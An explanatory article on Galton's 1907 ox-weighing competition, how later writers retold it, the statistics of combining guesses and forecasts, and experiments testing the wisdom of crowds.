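# Galton's ox and the wisdom of crowds in forecasting

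## The 1907 ox-weighing competition and how it was retold

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that the combined judgment of many people is often closer to the truth than most of their individual judgments. Operators of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and of websites that pool forecasts cite this idea as a reason to trust their numbers. The usual illustration is a weight-judging competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, England, in the autumn of 1906. Francis Galton, an English statistician and a leading advocate of eugenics, borrowed the entry cards and found that the middle guess of 787 people came within about 1% of the right answer.

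Galton's article contained small errors in its main figures. Later writers who retold the story replaced his statistic with another and gave him a motive that his own texts hardly support.

### The competition and Galton's table

Galton's short article *Vox Populi* (*Nature*, 1907) describes a contest at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition. For sixpence, anyone could buy a stamped and numbered card and write on it their name, address and guess at a fat ox's dressed weight, the weight of the carcass after slaughter and butchering. The best guesses won prizes. The organisers issued about 800 cards, of which Galton discarded 13 as defective or illegible, leaving 787.

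Galton thought the guesses were good data. The fee discouraged practical jokers, the prizes gave people a reason to try, and no orator had stirred their emotions. Some of the competitors were butchers and farmers, a few of them highly expert. He supposed the others relied on whatever information they could pick up and on their own fancies.

Galton ordered the guesses from lightest to heaviest and read off the value at every fifth centile. A centile is the value below which a given percentage of the guesses lie, so a quarter of the competitors guessed less than the 25th centile. The 50th centile is the median, the middle value of the ordered list, which Galton called the "middlemost estimate". About half of his table follows. The last column gives the distances he would have expected if the guesses had followed a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that errors of measurement often follow.

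| Centile | Guess (lb) | Distance from the median (lb) | Distance on a normal curve (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1074 | −133 | −90 |
| 15 | 1126 | −81 | −57 |
| 25 | 1162 | −45 | −37 |
| 35 | 1181 | −26 | −21 |
| 45 | 1197 | −10 | −7 |
| 50 | 1207 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 1214 | +7 | +7 |
| 65 | 1225 | +18 | +21 |
| 75 | 1236 | +29 | +37 |
| 85 | 1254 | +47 | +57 |
| 95 | 1293 | +86 | +90 |

Galton gave the dressed weight as 1198 lb, so the median guess of 1207 lb was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8%. Individual competitors generally did much worse, with half of them guessing below 1162 lb or above 1236 lb.

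The guesses were also lopsided. The guess at the 5th centile was 133 lb below the median, while the guess at the 95th was only 86 lb above it. Galton wrote that it was as if the competitors' errors had first been normally distributed, and the competitors had then magnified the negative ones and shrunk the positive ones. He did not claim to know why, but he suggested that competitors might have used a few different methods or formulae, so that the guesses were a mixture.

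Because of this lopsidedness, the mean and median differ, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The mean is the sum of the guesses divided by their number, so it depends on the size of every guess. Changing a guess of 1000 lb to 900 lb would lower the mean slightly but leave the median unchanged. In Plymouth, the mean was below the median because the light guesses were further from the median than the heavy ones. Galton did not report the standard deviation, which measures how widely the guesses spread around their mean and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. His pupil and biographer Karl Pearson (1924), in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, calculated it as 61.895 lb, about 5% of the animal's weight.

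### The case for the middlemost vote

Galton had a political reason for preferring the median. He had explained it a week earlier in a letter to *Nature*, "One Vote, One Value", using the examples of a jury assessing damages and a council fixing a sum of money. Each member has a figure in mind and an equal vote. More than half of the members will think any sum above the median too high, or any sum below it too low, and can vote it down, so the median is the only sum that a majority would not oppose.

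The mean fails this test, and Galton also objected that it gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. If eleven jurors favour £100 and the twelfth favours £1,300, the mean is £200, double what the other eleven think right, while the median is still £100. Pearson, in his chapter *Statistical Investigations*, accepted the argument for votes of this kind, though he generally preferred the mean for careful measurements. In *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* he attributed Galton's frequent use of the median elsewhere to a "great love of brief analysis" and a dislike of arithmetic.

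The argument identifies the figure a majority will accept, but that figure may be inaccurate. If nearly all the members of a jury undervalue an injury, their median will be much too low, even though no other figure could beat it in a vote. In the ox competition the right answer was known, so Galton could treat the 787 cards as ballots and measure how far their median was from the ox's actual weight. He found the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

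Galton applied that conclusion to politics in *Vox Populi* by suggesting that the average competitor was probably about as well suited to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Readers of *Nature* soon responded to this comparison.

### Letters to *Nature*

R. H. Hooker's letter appeared on 21 March 1907, two weeks after the article. He wished that Galton had also given the mean, and he estimated it from the published table. He took each of the ten values at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th centile to stand for a tenth of the crowd, and averaged them to approximate the mean of all the guesses. The result is 1196 lb, which Hooker pointed out was much closer to the reported weight than the median was.

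Hooker also doubted that the competition had tested popular judgment, since buyers and sellers of cattle made their living by such estimates. He also wondered about their habits. A butcher who has spent years buying animals by eye may have learned to guess low for safety, and a farmer selling them may guess high. If Hooker was right, the crowd's accuracy depended partly on the proportion of butchers to farmers among the entrants, and he asked Galton whether he knew it.

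Galton replied on 28 March. He said that he had not meant to enter the technical dispute over means and medians, and repeated that the verdict of a ballot box must be the median. He then gave the mean of all the guesses, which Hooker had asked for. It was 1197 lb, one pound away from Hooker's shortcut estimate. Galton drew a lesson about the usefulness of small, orderly tables but did not mention that the mean was more accurate than his median. According to the entry *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* in the catalogue of the Galton Papers, the physicist Oliver Lodge also wrote to Galton in 1907 to ask for the average, and his letters are accompanied by a calculation of the mean by G. T. Preece, a junior lecturer in mathematics.

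The same issue of *Nature* carried a letter from F. H. Perry-Coste of Polperro in Cornwall, where such competitions were very popular. He suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or other people who worked with cattle. He knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already one of the best judges of weight in the district. Many competitors entered often, compared notes afterwards and corrected their next guesses. If he was right, Galton had measured the judgment of experts, who knew far more about cattle than most voters know about politics.

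Galton gave three reasons for thinking that many non-experts had taken part. Eight hundred people were too many to be mostly experts. The highest and lowest guesses were abnormally wild. And the sporting instinct that leads people who know little about horses to bet on races might well lead them to bet on oxen. He admitted that he had no facts to test this inference and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

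The table gives some support to the second reason, since one competitor in twenty guessed more than 120 lb too low. But a fairly small minority of novices could account for these low guesses. The analogy with voters depends on what share of the 787 competitors were skilled at judging the weight of an ox, which nobody can now determine.

### What the archive shows

A century later, Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, compared the article with Galton's working papers at University College London. The competition's organiser had written to Galton that the carcass weighed 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1197 lb (a hundredweight is 112 lb and a quarter is 28 lb). The published median was also wrong. The median of 787 guesses is the 394th in order, which is 1208 lb in Galton's worksheets. The correct median was therefore 11 lb above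 the true weight, an error of 0.9%.

Wallis reconstructed how the mistakes arose. On 4 February 1907 Galton wrote to his nephew that the average was "11 lbs. wrong", which is correct for the median. His handwritten draft gave the median as 1208 lb and the error as 11 lb, but he miscopied the weight of the ox as 1198 lb, so the figures no longer agreed. Someone then noticed the inconsistency and changed the median to 1207 lb and the error to 9 lb, leaving the miscopied weight in place. Galton seems never to have noticed, since he repeated the published figures in his autobiography the following year.

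The corrections make the median slightly less accurate and the mean more accurate. The corrected mean of 1197 lb matches the true weight to the pound, even though most of the crowd guessed too high. In ascending order, 1197 lb was the 353rd guess, with 352 below it and 434 above. The low guesses missed by more on average, so the errors cancelled out in the mean.

Wallis found that a single competitor made the 353rd guess, which was the ox's exact weight. This contradicts a popular embellishment of the story, repeated in an article in Vice, that no one guessed correctly. The embellishment is true only of the misprinted weight of 1198 lb, which nobody can have entered because, by Wallis's account, no one guessed a pound above or below the winner. The mean therefore equalled the best individual guess in Plymouth but did not beat it.

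Judging by Galton's table, only about one competitor in ten came closer to the true weight than the median guess did.

Galton published the mean of the guesses in a letter three weeks after his article. Pearson recalculated it in 1924 and reported 1197 lb "after some labour". Wallis thinks that Pearson had overlooked the figure in Galton's letter. The recalculation has caused some confusion about dates, because readers who know only Pearson's account can easily conclude that the mean was discovered after Galton's death.

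### Surowiecki's version

Most people who know the story today got it, directly or second-hand, from *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) by the journalist James Surowiecki, which opens with the Plymouth show. In his account, which leaves out the median, the crowd's mean guess was 1197 lb, the ox weighed 1198 lb, and the judgment was "essentially perfect". Reviewers repeated this version. *Delusions of the masses* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education, called the collective judgment "all but perfect".

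Surowiecki also turned the episode into a story in which Galton wanted to prove that the average voter was capable of very little, "undoubtedly" expected the crowd's average to be far off, and was refuted by his own data. There is some basis for this. Galton believed that only a few people had the qualities a healthy society needed, and Surowiecki quotes Galton's earlier remark about the scarcely credible "stupidity and wrong-headedness" of many men and women. Galton's mild surprise at the result also suggests that he had expected the crowd to do worse.

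But nothing in the 1907 texts says that Galton aimed to discredit voters. He opened *Vox Populi* by observing that in democratic days any investigation of popular judgments is of interest, and a week earlier he had advised juries and councils on how to get a fair verdict from votes of equal weight. Surowiecki inferred the motive from Galton's general opinions and stated it as fact. Later retellings made the claim stronger. By 2012, The Marginalian's *The Wisdom of Crowds* was saying that Galton "set out to confirm" the thesis that crowds are foolish, which the post took from a Victorian book on popular manias.

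Surowiecki quotes Galton as writing in *Nature* that "many non-experts competed", like clerks who bet on horses, but *Vox Populi* contains no such sentence. The closest passage in Galton's published letters is the third reason in his reply to Perry-Coste, which he offered as an inference he could not check.

Surowiecki named four conditions for a crowd to be wise. The first is diversity of opinion, which means that each person should have some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts. The second is independence, which means that people do not take their opinions from those around them. The third is decentralisation, which lets people specialise and draw on local knowledge. The fourth is aggregation, a way to turn the private judgments into one collective answer. He reasoned that every guess consists of information and error, and that in a large and diverse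 group of independent people the errors cancel, leaving the information.

The Plymouth competition fits these conditions fairly well, though the guesses may not have been fully independent if the regulars compared notes from one show to the next. Galton's own scheme for juries fits them less well, because he wanted jurors to discuss the case before writing down their separate figures.

Surowiecki moved on from the ox to forecasting, and in particular to what he called decision markets, now better known as prediction markets. These markets trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and their users read the price as a probability. His main example was the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa's business school had run since 1988. A contract there might pay $1 if a particular candidate won an election, so a price of 80 cents meant that the traders as a group gave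 the candidate roughly an 80% chance. Surowiecki was baffled that companies took so little interest in such markets. He wrote that, given the right conditions and problems, the markets' diversity, independence and decentralisation "are guaranteed to make for good group decisions".

The Plymouth competitors guessed the weight of an ox that stood in front of them, writing their guesses on separate cards, and many had judged hundreds of similar animals. Traders in a prediction market, by contrast, forecast an event that has not happened yet, and they can see the current price, which reflects the judgment of everyone who traded before them. The Plymouth result therefore does not show that traders' judgments are independent.

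### The dispute of 2007

In October 2007 two economists, David Levy and Sandra Peart, accused Surowiecki of getting Galton wrong. Their earlier paper, *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (2002), had reprinted and discussed "One Vote, One Value" and *Vox Populi*. (A robust estimate is one that a few extreme values cannot shift far.) Levy and Peart wrote that Surowiecki had replaced Galton's median with a mean that Pearson first calculated in 1924, and they asked whether someone had changed the story deliberately. They treated it as an example of how experts pass on false information. The economist Robin Hanson publicised the charge in a blog post, *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* (2007), and his colleague Bryan Caplan did the same at Econlib (2007).

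Surowiecki replied in the comments on both blogs, harshly criticizing Levy and Peart for spreading a false claim in a paper about how false claims spread. Galton had published the mean himself, on 28 March 1907. The reference was in the notes to *The Wisdom of Crowds*, but Levy and Peart had not checked it.

Levy and Peart fully conceded the factual error. They took the paper down, thanked Surowiecki for the correction and apologised, and Levy added a longer personal apology a few days later. They still maintained a narrower claim, that anyone who learns the story from Surowiecki misses the argument about majority rule that Galton had told it to make. Galton had defended the median before he reported the mean, defended it again in the letter that contained the mean, and returned to it in his autobiography. Surowiecki replied that which average Galton preferred was irrelevant to his book,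 which used the competition to illustrate how good group judgments can be.

Surowiecki reported a mean that Galton did calculate, and he was entitled to build on it. But in writing that Galton calculated the mean "among other things," he omitted that Galton did so because a correspondent asked, and that Galton thought it the wrong way to count votes.

Levy and Peart quoted a passage from Galton's autobiography, *Memories of My Life* (1908), that matters more for the wisdom of crowds than the quarrel over averages does. Surowiecki's closing quotation, in which Galton calls the result creditable to democratic judgment, comes from the same passage, but Surowiecki left out the qualification in the next sentence. There Galton, who by then mostly agreed with Perry-Coste, wrote that the share of competitors practised in judging weights "undoubtedly surpassed" the share of ordinary voters who are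 versed in politics.

### One ox

Caplan remarked during the dispute that, despite Levy's love of medians, the mean was closer to the truth in this case. He was right, but one case doesn't show which of the two to use. Pearson had already shown how easy it is to find a good rule once the answer is known, which doesn't help someone who has to choose a rule beforehand. For instance, the midpoint between the 25th and 75th centiles is 1199 lb, and he listed four more pairs of centiles whose midpoints were all closer than the median.

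The competition proves that a large, mixed and uncoordinated group can produce a better estimate than nearly all of its members. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the many retellings add no evidence because they all rest on the same 787 cards. Cattle shows held many such competitions, but Plymouth's is the one that a famous statistician wrote up, and it would have made a poor opening for a book on the wisdom of crowds if the median had been off by a tenth.

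At the end of *Vox Populi*, Galton urged the larger cattle shows to keep their cards and lend them out for study. Three weeks later he also asked for the competitors' occupations. Such data from several competitions would have shown whether crowds tend to err in the same direction from one ox to the next, and whether their accuracy depended on the butchers among them.

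## The mathematics of combining guesses

Some facts about averages hold for every crowd, and they account for part of what happened in Plymouth.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The best known of these facts bears the name of the social scientist Scott Page. Take any set of guesses, with mean m and true value T. A single guess g misses the truth by g − T, which is the distance from the guess to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth. Squaring this sum gives

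(g − T)² = (g − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(g − m)(m − T).

Now average over the whole crowd. The last term vanishes, because the distances of the guesses above the mean exactly balance the distances of those below it. The average of (g − m)² is the variance, which Page calls the diversity of the guesses. Rearranging gives his diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses.

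The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 61.9 lb, so their variance was about 3,830 squared pounds. The mean guess and the true weight were both 1197 lb, so the crowd's error was zero and the average squared error of the individual guesses was also about 3,830.

The derivation does not require the crowd to be accurate. If the same people had made the same guesses about an ox of 1297 lb, the mean would have missed by 100 lb. Its squared error would have been 10,000, the average squared error about 13,830, and the difference still 3,830. The guesses do not have to be independent either, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. Since a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error can never exceed the average squared error.

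The crowd can satisfy this guarantee and still do worse than most of its members, because a few terrible guesses can inflate the average squared error. Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 200. The mean is 110, so nine of the ten beat the crowd, yet the crowd's squared error is 100 and the average squared error is 1,000. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) reports a survey in which about 85% of the economists beat the group's mean.

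In Plymouth, by contrast, only 11 or 12% of the competitors came as close to the true weight as the median, which was off by 11 lb. Their guesses lay between 1186 lb, at about the 38th or 39th centile of the table in *Vox Populi*, and the median itself, at the 50th.

People also misread the theorem to mean that more diversity reduces the collective error, because the variance has a minus sign in front of it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who defends democracy partly on the benefits of diversity, wrote that an extra unit of diversity reduces the collective error as much as an extra unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that both terms depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. In his example with two guessers, the variance more than triples, but the squared error of the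 mean grows more than fortyfold.

If a crowd's mean guess is 20 lb too high, a newcomer who guesses 30 lb too low is 50 lb below the mean, and one who guesses 70 lb too high is 50 lb above it. Adding either one changes the crowd's diversity, measured by the variance of its guesses, by the same amount, but the first brings the mean closer to the truth and the second moves it further away. Page knew this, and in a passage that Romaniega quotes, he wrote that choosing the most diverse group of three "makes even less sense" than choosing the three most accurate people.

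### Correlated errors and shared bias

The theorem describes a crowd once the answer is known. Predicting the accuracy of a mean in advance requires assumptions about the errors. Suppose each judge's error averages zero over many questions and has the same variance, V. If the errors are also independent, the mean of n judges has an error variance of V/n. With a standard deviation of 62 lb and 787 judges, the typical error of the mean is about 2 lb.

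Judges who learned the trade from the same people, or who look at the same misleading feature of the animal, have correlated errors. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the mean now includes a contribution of rV from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges, as well as V from each judge:

variance of the mean = [nV + n(n − 1)rV] / n² = V × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

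If n judges' guesses each have variance V and every pair of guesses has correlation r, their average has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent guesses, each with variance V, has variance V/k. Setting the two equal shows that averaging n correlated guesses reduces variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

| Correlation r | 10 judges | 100 judges | 787 judges | Limit |
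|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 787 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1 between judges, which is not high, 787 judges are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the typical error of their mean is about 20 lb instead of 2 lb. If the correlation is r, the crowd is never equivalent to more than 1/r independent judges, however many people join. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit by assuming that every pair of judges is equally correlated, which is only roughly true of real crowds. Statisticians have known the general result for decades. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

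*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine AI language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Galton's cards cannot be used to estimate r because they all concern one ox. If something about the ox misled everyone by the same amount, all the guesses would shift together and their spread would stay the same.

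Shared bias is an error in the same direction on ox after ox. If most competitors habitually guess 50 lb too high, the mean of a thousand guesses will be about 50 lb too high, and so will the mean of a million. Writing b for the bias, the expected squared error of the mean is

b² + V × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Adding judges reduces only the second term, and only down to rV. Correlated errors without a bias vary in direction from question to question, so they roughly cancel over a long series of questions, though not on any single one. A bias never cancels, but someone with records of past competitions could measure and subtract it.

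The popular explanation that individual errors cancel therefore works only if the guessers share no bias. Reia and Fontanari argue that this is too much to assume, because people whose guesses scatter evenly around the truth are "the ultimate experts", who in a sense already know the answer.

### Median or mean

Galton's objection that cranks can distort an average applies to estimates as well as to votes. If a 788th competitor in Plymouth had written 100,000 lb, the mean would have risen by about 125 lb, to 1322 lb, and more than nine-tenths of the competitors would have been closer to the correct weight than the mean was. The median would have moved by half a place in the ordered list.

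The median ignores how far away the other guesses are, which protects it from extreme guesses but makes it less precise than the mean when errors follow a normal curve. In that case, the median of about 157 guesses is only as precise as the mean of 100. Extreme guesses were more common in Plymouth than a normal curve predicts, which narrows the mean's advantage and can reverse it. A common compromise is to discard an equal number of the highest and lowest guesses and average the rest. Wallis notes that this would have made the Plymouth estimate worse by moving it from the mean of 1197 lb towards the median.

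Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the mean also depends on the scale of measurement. Experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity will have one average on a linear scale and a different one on a logarithmic scale. The median is the same expert's estimate on both scales, at least when the number of experts is odd.

Galton's argument for the median was about voting, and Dietrich and List extend it to strategic behaviour. An expert who thinks that her colleagues' estimates are too low can raise the mean by reporting a higher figure than she believes. She cannot do this to the median. If her honest estimate is already above it, raising the estimate further changes nothing, and lowering it can only move the median the wrong way. (The Plymouth competitors had no reason to try, because the prizes were for individual accuracy.)

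Medians can be inconsistent with one another when a group estimates several linked quantities. Dietrich and List imagine three experts forecasting a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, the product of the two.

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
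| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the group's combined figures are not. The median output per worker times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, while the median GDP is €2,900 billion. The means don't match either, since the mean output per worker (€103,000) times the mean number of workers (30 million) is €3,090 billion, which differs from the mean GDP.

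A cleverer rule will not solve this without giving something up. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any judgments that are consistent for each individual.
- It always produces consistent collective judgments.
- It treats all the judges alike.
- When the group splits between two sets of judgments, it does not favour either set in advance.
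- The collective figure for each quantity depends only on the individual figures for that quantity.
- If one judge switches to the group's judgments, the group's judgments stay the same.

The mean breaks the last condition. If half the judges say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it moves if someone changes from 10 to 15. A second theorem shows that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs and is immune to strategic misreporting must satisfy both of the last two conditions. A group that insists on the first four conditions therefore has to accept that some members can sometimes gain by misreporting.

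Dietrich and List suggest taking medians only for the basic quantities and calculating the rest. The results depend on which quantities the group treats as basic. With output per worker and the number of workers as the basic quantities, GDP comes to €2,756 billion. If the group starts from GDP and the number of workers instead, GDP is €2,900 billion and output per worker rises from €106,000 to about €111,500.

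A theorem also gives conditions under which the median guess is likely to be exactly right. Suppose that the judges are independent and alike, and that each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and also more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. Then the probability that the median is exactly right rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. This generalises the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

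The Plymouth crowd probably failed this test. Of the 787 competitors, 434 (55%) guessed too high. If that reflects a general tendency among such people to overestimate the weight of such an ox, a larger crowd would still have settled near 1208 lb.

Dietrich and List call the assumptions "very unrealistic" and offer a weaker theorem that allows for misleading situations, in which most people are likely to err in the same direction. Larger groups are still more reliable under this theorem, as long as misleading situations are less likely than situations that favour the right answer just as strongly, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

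### Scoring probabilities

A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, so probability forecasts need a different measure of error. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

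Scoring forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happens. If she believes that sun has a 70% chance, cloud 20% and rain 10%, she expects to receive 0.54 for telling the truth and 0.70 for saying that sun is certain.

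The diversity prediction theorem applies to Brier scores, with 0 or 1 as the true value. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the forecasts.

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

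The average of several calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated itself. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that such averages tend to be too close to 50%, because averaging does not add up the forecasters' separate evidence.

### Deriving extremizing

Suppose three forecasters start from 50%, and each then finds a piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%. We can work out what they should conclude together by converting the probabilities to odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each forecaster went from odds of 1 to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3.

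If the three pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, their effects on the odds multiply. The joint odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7, a probability of about 93%. If all three forecasters read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 70%.

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns this multiplication into addition. Each forecaster's log-odds are about 0.85. With separate evidence the joint figure is the sum, 2.54, which is three times the average, while with the same evidence it equals the average. Extremizing covers the cases in between by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor a:

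combined log-odds = a × average log-odds.

In this example a factor of 1 leaves the forecast at 70%, 1.5 gives 78%, 2 gives 84% and 3 gives 93%.

The right factor depends on more than the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people each see it land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability should be 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips.

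How much to extremize depends on how much of the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues model n forecasters who each have the same amount of information, with any two sharing a fraction s of it. They find that the typical extremizing factor, measured on a scale similar to log-odds, is n/(1 + (n − 1)s) multiplied by a second term that increases with how much the group knows in total. The first term is the formula for correlated judges, with shared information in place of correlated errors. For three forecasters who share half their information, it equals 1.5. The factor is only a typical value, and in some cases extremizing makes the forecast worse.

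The starting point matters as well. Suppose the three forecasters began at 10%, and separate evidence raised each of them to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 27/7, so all three together raise the probability to about 86%. But multiplying the average log-odds by three gives about 7%, because it counts the low starting point three times and so treats each 30% as evidence against the event. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) makes the general point that adding log-odds without subtracting the starting point counts it more than once.

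When forecasters are overconfident, the average of their log-odds should be multiplied by a smaller factor. For two forecasters with separate evidence, the factor would normally be 2, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the plain average is exactly right if each forecaster states log-odds twice as large as the evidence warrants.

Someone choosing an extremizing factor therefore needs to know what estimate the forecasters started from, how much evidence they share and how far they overstate or understate that evidence. Organisers may know roughly whether their forecasters worked together, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises little extremizing for close collaborators and much more for people with widely different sources. To set the amount, organisers need past forecasts with known outcomes.

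## Controlled experiments on crowd judgment

In the summer of 2015, *Planet Money*, an economics programme on the American radio network NPR, repeated Galton's competition with a cow. Kestenbaum (2015), in *Weighty Issue*, described how the team found a cow named Penelope and a large enough scale at a farm fair in New Jersey. They posted her photograph online and invited anyone to guess her weight. According to NPR's *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015), the average guess was 1,287 lb and Penelope weighed 1,355 lb, so the crowd was 68 lb, or 5%, too low.

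This crowd was more than twenty times as large as Plymouth's, but its error was larger. Even with a standard deviation of 400 lb, the mean of independent guesses without shared bias would typically have been only about 3 lb off. Nearly all of the 68 lb error must therefore come from errors the guessers had in common, perhaps because they all judged from the same photograph. Self-described cow experts did slightly worse than the crowd as a whole, with an average 83 lb off. This does not support Perry-Coste's suspicion that practical experience explained the Plymouth crowd's accuracy, though working with cows presumably teaches less about their weights than buying and slaughtering them does.

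### A thousand questions

Guesses about one cow or one ox can't show how often crowds do well, so Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested crowds on 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. The areas ranged from the populations of countries and the prices of products to dog breeds and logic puzzles. For each area, student volunteers found collections of questions online and picked 20 at random. The researchers avoided only questions that everyone could answer or that nobody could learn to answer. They recruited 1,707 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected about 510,000 answers.

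In the control condition, where nobody saw anyone else's answers, an average of more than 100 people answered each question. Simoiu and colleagues took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for multiple-choice ones, then ranked it among the individual answers. For numerical questions, the crowd's answer ranked at the 66th percentile on average, beating about two-thirds of the people. The Plymouth median ranked at about the 88th percentile by the same measure, so Galton happened to find a better result than crowds usually achieve.

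The crowd's average rank on multiple-choice questions was lower, at the 60th percentile, partly because of ties. If 80% of people answer a question correctly and the crowd does too, the crowd beats 20% and ties with the rest. This puts it at the 60th percentile, the highest rank it could reach on that question. If the most popular answer is wrong, the crowd ties with everyone else who was wrong and ranks below the 50th percentile. The crowd got 28% of these questions wrong, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

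The crowd did much better over a whole subject area than on single questions. When Simoiu and colleagues scored everyone on all 20 questions in an area, the crowd's average rank rose to the 86th percentile for numerical areas and the 87th for multiple-choice ones. Most people who beat the crowd on one question lost to it on others, while the crowd was seldom very bad. The gain was largest where nobody was consistently good. The crowd's rank rose by 32 percentage points for retail prices but by only 13 for the populations of countries, because some people knew that subject and consistently beat the crowd.

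This is much better evidence than the ox for the modest claim that a crowd's answer usually beats a typical member's and is more reliable over many questions. It provides less evidence about forecasting, since only five of the 50 areas concerned future events, such as elections and the Academy Awards.

### Seeing other people's guesses

Surowiecki listed independence among his conditions for a wise crowd. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this condition in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in Zurich in twelve groups of twelve. The students answered each of six questions about Switzerland five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. For two questions they learned nothing about one another's guesses, for two they saw their group's mean after each round, and for the other two they saw every guess in their group.

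Everyone made their first guesses alone. The geometric mean in the table is the average of the logarithms of the guesses, converted back to an ordinary number, so very large guesses affect it less than they affect the arithmetic mean.

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
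| New inhabitants of Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The mean, which was exact in Plymouth, was more than 14 times too high on two of the six questions because a few students had the order of magnitude badly wrong. Such errors are hard to make when people can see the ox they are judging. These extreme guesses affected the median much less, but most students tended to guess low, so the median was too low on every question and less than half the true value on three.

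Lorenz and colleagues measured accuracy using the logarithms of the guesses. When students saw each other's guesses, the spread within their groups shrank sharply over five rounds, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. These students also became more confident than those in the control condition.

The paper's title makes the effect on accuracy sound worse than it was. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance falls and the error of the mean does not rise, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. But the group's range became a less reliable guide to the truth, so anyone who took the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. Lorenz and colleagues gave each group of twelve a score of 6 if the truth lay between the two middle guesses and 0 if it lay outside all of them, and this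 score was about one point lower when students had seen other guesses.

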